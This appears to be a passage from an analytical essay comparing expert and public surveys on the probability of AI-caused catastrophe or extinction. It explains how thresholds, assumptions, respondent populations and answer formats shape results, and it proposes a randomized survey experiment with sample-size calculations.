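The word "catastrophic" can hide large differences in the events that experts are judging. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The LEAP experts gave an AI-caused catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030. But the MIT study used a far lower threshold, which *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the same study, gives as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". A bad enough wave of fraud could meet that threshold without killing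 anyone. The two groups of experts also differed, so the definition may not explain the whole gap between their estimates.

### Assuming that AI advances quickly

The institute also asked the LEAP experts to suppose that AI progress up to 2030 would be slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows the experts' median probabilities of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

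| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress doubles the experts' median probability for 2100 from 5% to 10%. If a probability of 10% or more counts as concern, at least half of these experts are concerned when they assume rapid progress, and at most half are when they don't make that assumption. Quoting the 10% without stating the assumption would make the panel look twice as worried as it was.

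The AI Impacts long-run question makes a much weaker assumption, that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. The aggregate forecast in 2022 gave a 50% chance that it would be feasible by 2060. Many respondents therefore already expected it eventually, and being told to assume it would exist would hardly have changed their answers. This assumption probably explains little of the gap with the NLP Metasurvey.

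### Who answers

Differences between populations can be larger still. In an "adversarial collaboration", the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk for the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptical one. Because the institute chose participants for their disagreement, the gap shows how far apart informed people can be on a single question but doesn't measure how common either view is.

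Less deliberate selection also affects results. In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nobody answered below 5%. With a 10% cut-off, at least three quarters of them count as concerned.

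That question covered every cause, from nuclear war to pandemics, so part of the 25% may have nothing to do with AI. Among the LEAP experts, the median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 10%, twice the median for one caused by AI. The respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power. Even so, neither point is likely to explain the whole gap between the 25% and the 5% that machine-learning authors typically gave, since people who work on existential risk usually do so because they think it is high.

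Superforecasters are often more sceptical than subject experts, but this depends on the event. In the 2022 tournament, their median probability of extinction from AI was an eighth of the AI experts' median. On the 2026 question about an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, they gave 70%, more than the experts' 62%. An analyst therefore can't apply one correction for superforecasters to every question.

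The eightfold difference in the tournament is also uncertain. Grace and colleagues quote 95% confidence intervals of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters'. These overlap because only about 30 AI experts answered.

"Expert" can also mean different groups. The AI experts of 2022 put the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity by 2100 at 12%, while the LEAP experts of 2026 put it at 5%. This fall may only reflect a change in who was answering, rather than a decline in experts' concern as AI became more powerful. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists its 277 experts as 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. If the panel had a similar make-up in 2026, fewer than a quarter of its experts were computer scientists.

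Answers to agreement questions depend just as much on who is surveyed. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

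NLP and machine-learning researchers are much more alike than any of these groups, and some people belong to both. Nobody has shown which of the two is more worried. AI Impacts asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest. If its published answers include the area, an analyst could calculate the share of NLP specialists who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If that share were close to the share among other respondents, the difference in population would be unlikely to explain the 2022 gap.

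Even similar samples of researchers can answer nearly the same question differently. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by another team of authors at NeurIPS and ICML, the two venues that AI Impacts used in 2022. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. Opinion may have dipped in 2019. Heaping of answers on round numbers could also have exaggerated a small difference, as it seems to have done with the answers about loss of control.

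### Both kinds of question, put to the same people

In all these comparisons, the answers differ for several reasons. Asking the same people to rate a statement and to give a probability removes the differences in population and date. The closest examples surveyed the public, using a statement about whether AI risk should be a priority rather than whether catastrophe is plausible. They used the May 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

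Rethink Priorities, a research organization, put the statement to 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023 and asked them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It weighted the answers to represent the adult population.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the statement | 59% |
| Neutral | 12% |
| Disagreed | 26% |
| Median probability of extinction | 15% |
| Mean probability | 26% |
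| Most common answer | About 1% |
| Answered exactly 0% | 13% |

Half of the adults put the probability of extinction at about 15% or higher. If that were the cut-off for counting someone as concerned, the concerned group would be nine percentage points smaller than the group who agreed that the risk should be a global priority. So at least 9% of the adults agreed but gave a probability below 15%. The true number could be far higher, because Rethink Priorities published the two sets of answers separately, and without a cross-tabulation nobody can tell whether the people who agreed were mostly those with high estimates.

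People could disagree with the CAIS statement without thinking an AI catastrophe was unlikely. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common theme in people's explanations was that other problems mattered more. One respondent somewhat disagreed because it seemed "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and some NLP researchers wrote similar comments about the statement they were given. Only 2.9% of the explanations dismissed fears about AI as science fiction.

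In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked how likely extinction from AI was, with answers in words, and estimated that 66% of adults would choose "not at all likely". In June it asked for a percentage, and half gave 15% or more. If opinions hadn't changed in between, at least 16% of adults would have answered "not at all likely" to the first question and 15% or more to the second.

The switch from answers in words to answers in numbers explains the different results about extinction better than a shift in opinion does. Opinion may have shifted, since the Center for AI Safety published its statement between the two polls, but the share of people who did not worry about AI at all in everyday life only fell from 27% to 24%, which is too small a change to explain the difference. If the April question covered a shorter period, that would account for part of it. This comparison is probably the best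 evidence from the public that the answer format can change the share of people who appear to hold a view by tens of percentage points. Both polls asked direct questions, though, so the comparison doesn't show what effect an agreement item would have had.

The answer options also matter. Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, unlike the NLP Metasurvey. If Rethink Priorities had left out everyone who took no side, as the NLP Metasurvey did, agreement with the statement would have risen from 59% to 69%. In July 2023, a month after that poll, YouGov found that 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. Two competent polls of nearly the same population differed by 11 points on identical wording, almost as much as the NLP Metasurvey differed from AI Impacts.

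*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also used the statement from the Center for AI Safety, alongside the probability question adapted from AI Impacts. Its respondents attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026 based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after the talk. Before it, 93% of these 89 agreed with the statement and 57% put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 40% or higher, so at least 36% agreed but gave a probability below 40%.

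After the event, agreement rose by only three points, from 93% to 96%, because almost everyone already agreed. The share who put the risk at 40% or higher rose by eight points, to 65%, and strong agreement rose by 12 points, from 73% to 85%. Whether the talk seemed to have changed many minds would therefore depend on which figure an analyst used.

The Harvard estimates are hard to compare with the researchers' 5%. The Harvard audience chose to attend, and answered more than two years after the researchers did. The question was conditional on AI companies proceeding largely unimpeded, which should raise the estimates. The answer format may have raised them as well, because six of the seven ranges lay above 5% and each had a label in words. The range from 20% to 40% was labelled "possible but unlikely", so someone who thought extinction had a 2% chance might well choose it, even though the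 bottom of that range is ten times their estimate.

Agreement with the statement varied widely between groups even though the wording stayed the same. It was 93% in the Harvard audience, 70% among voters, and about 40% among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The two Harvard groups differed by more than 50 points. AI's large advances between 2024 and 2026 may explain part of that gap, but the audience's interest in the subject is the more obvious explanation.

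### An experiment with researchers

No published survey appears to have put an agreement item and a probability question about the same catastrophe to the same AI researchers. It would not be difficult. A team would choose one event, such as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, at some time before 2100. It would then divide one sample of researchers at random into three groups:

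- One group says whether it agrees that AI could plausibly cause this.
- One group gives the probability that AI will cause it.
- One group answers both questions, in random order.

All respondents would need the same ways to opt out, because otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of the question with the effect of dropping undecided people. The team should also decide what probability counts as concern before looking at the results. Otherwise, it could choose a cut-off that made the two groups match or differ.

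The number of people depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. Suppose 36% would agree and 48% would give at least 10%, as in 2022. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Each group then needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.36 × 0.64 + 0.48 × 0.52) / (0.48 − 0.36)² ≈ 260 people.

Three groups of 260 would require 780 respondents. At the 15% response rate that AI Impacts achieved in 2023, that would take about 5,200 invitations, and AI Impacts reached more than three times as many addresses. The NLP Metasurvey's 327 respondents would have been too few, because splitting them in half would have reliably revealed only a difference of about 15 points or more.

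A cheaper version, for which 520 people are enough, would ask everyone both questions in random order and prevent them from going back. Each person's first answer can then be treated as if they had been asked only that question, as long as they don't know another is coming.

The paired answers would show how personal thresholds are distributed, which no existing survey measures. Heaping makes the distribution easier to estimate, because many people will answer exactly 5% or exactly 10%. If 30% of those who answer 5% agree that the catastrophe is plausible, about 30% of them have a threshold of 5% or lower. If 70% of those who answer 10% agree, and thresholds are unrelated to credences, about 40% of researchers have a threshold above 5% but no higher than 10%.

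| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Nearly everyone at 10% or more agrees, and nearly everyone below 10% disagrees | Researchers share a threshold near 10%, and the two questions give the same camp at that cut-off |
| 36% agree, but 48% give at least 10% | The type of question alone can produce a gap as large as the one in 2022 |
| 48% agree and 48% give at least 10%, but many of them are different people | The totals match by coincidence, and one question can't replace the other |
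| People who rate the statement first give higher probabilities than people who start with the number | The statement influences the number, so a fair comparison needs first answers only |

A 12-point gap in the experiment would not prove that the question caused the gap in 2022. The milder event in the NLP Metasurvey should have raised agreement and the time limit should have lowered it, but these effects may not have cancelled out. To measure the effect of the event as well, the team could ask half of the sample about a nuclear-scale catastrophe and the other half about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Detecting a 12-point effect of the question for each event would take about 1,040 people with the smaller version of the experiment, fewer than half as many as answered the AI Impacts survey in 2023. Inviting authors from both the ACL venues and the machine-learning venues would show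 whether the two fields differ when they answer the same question.
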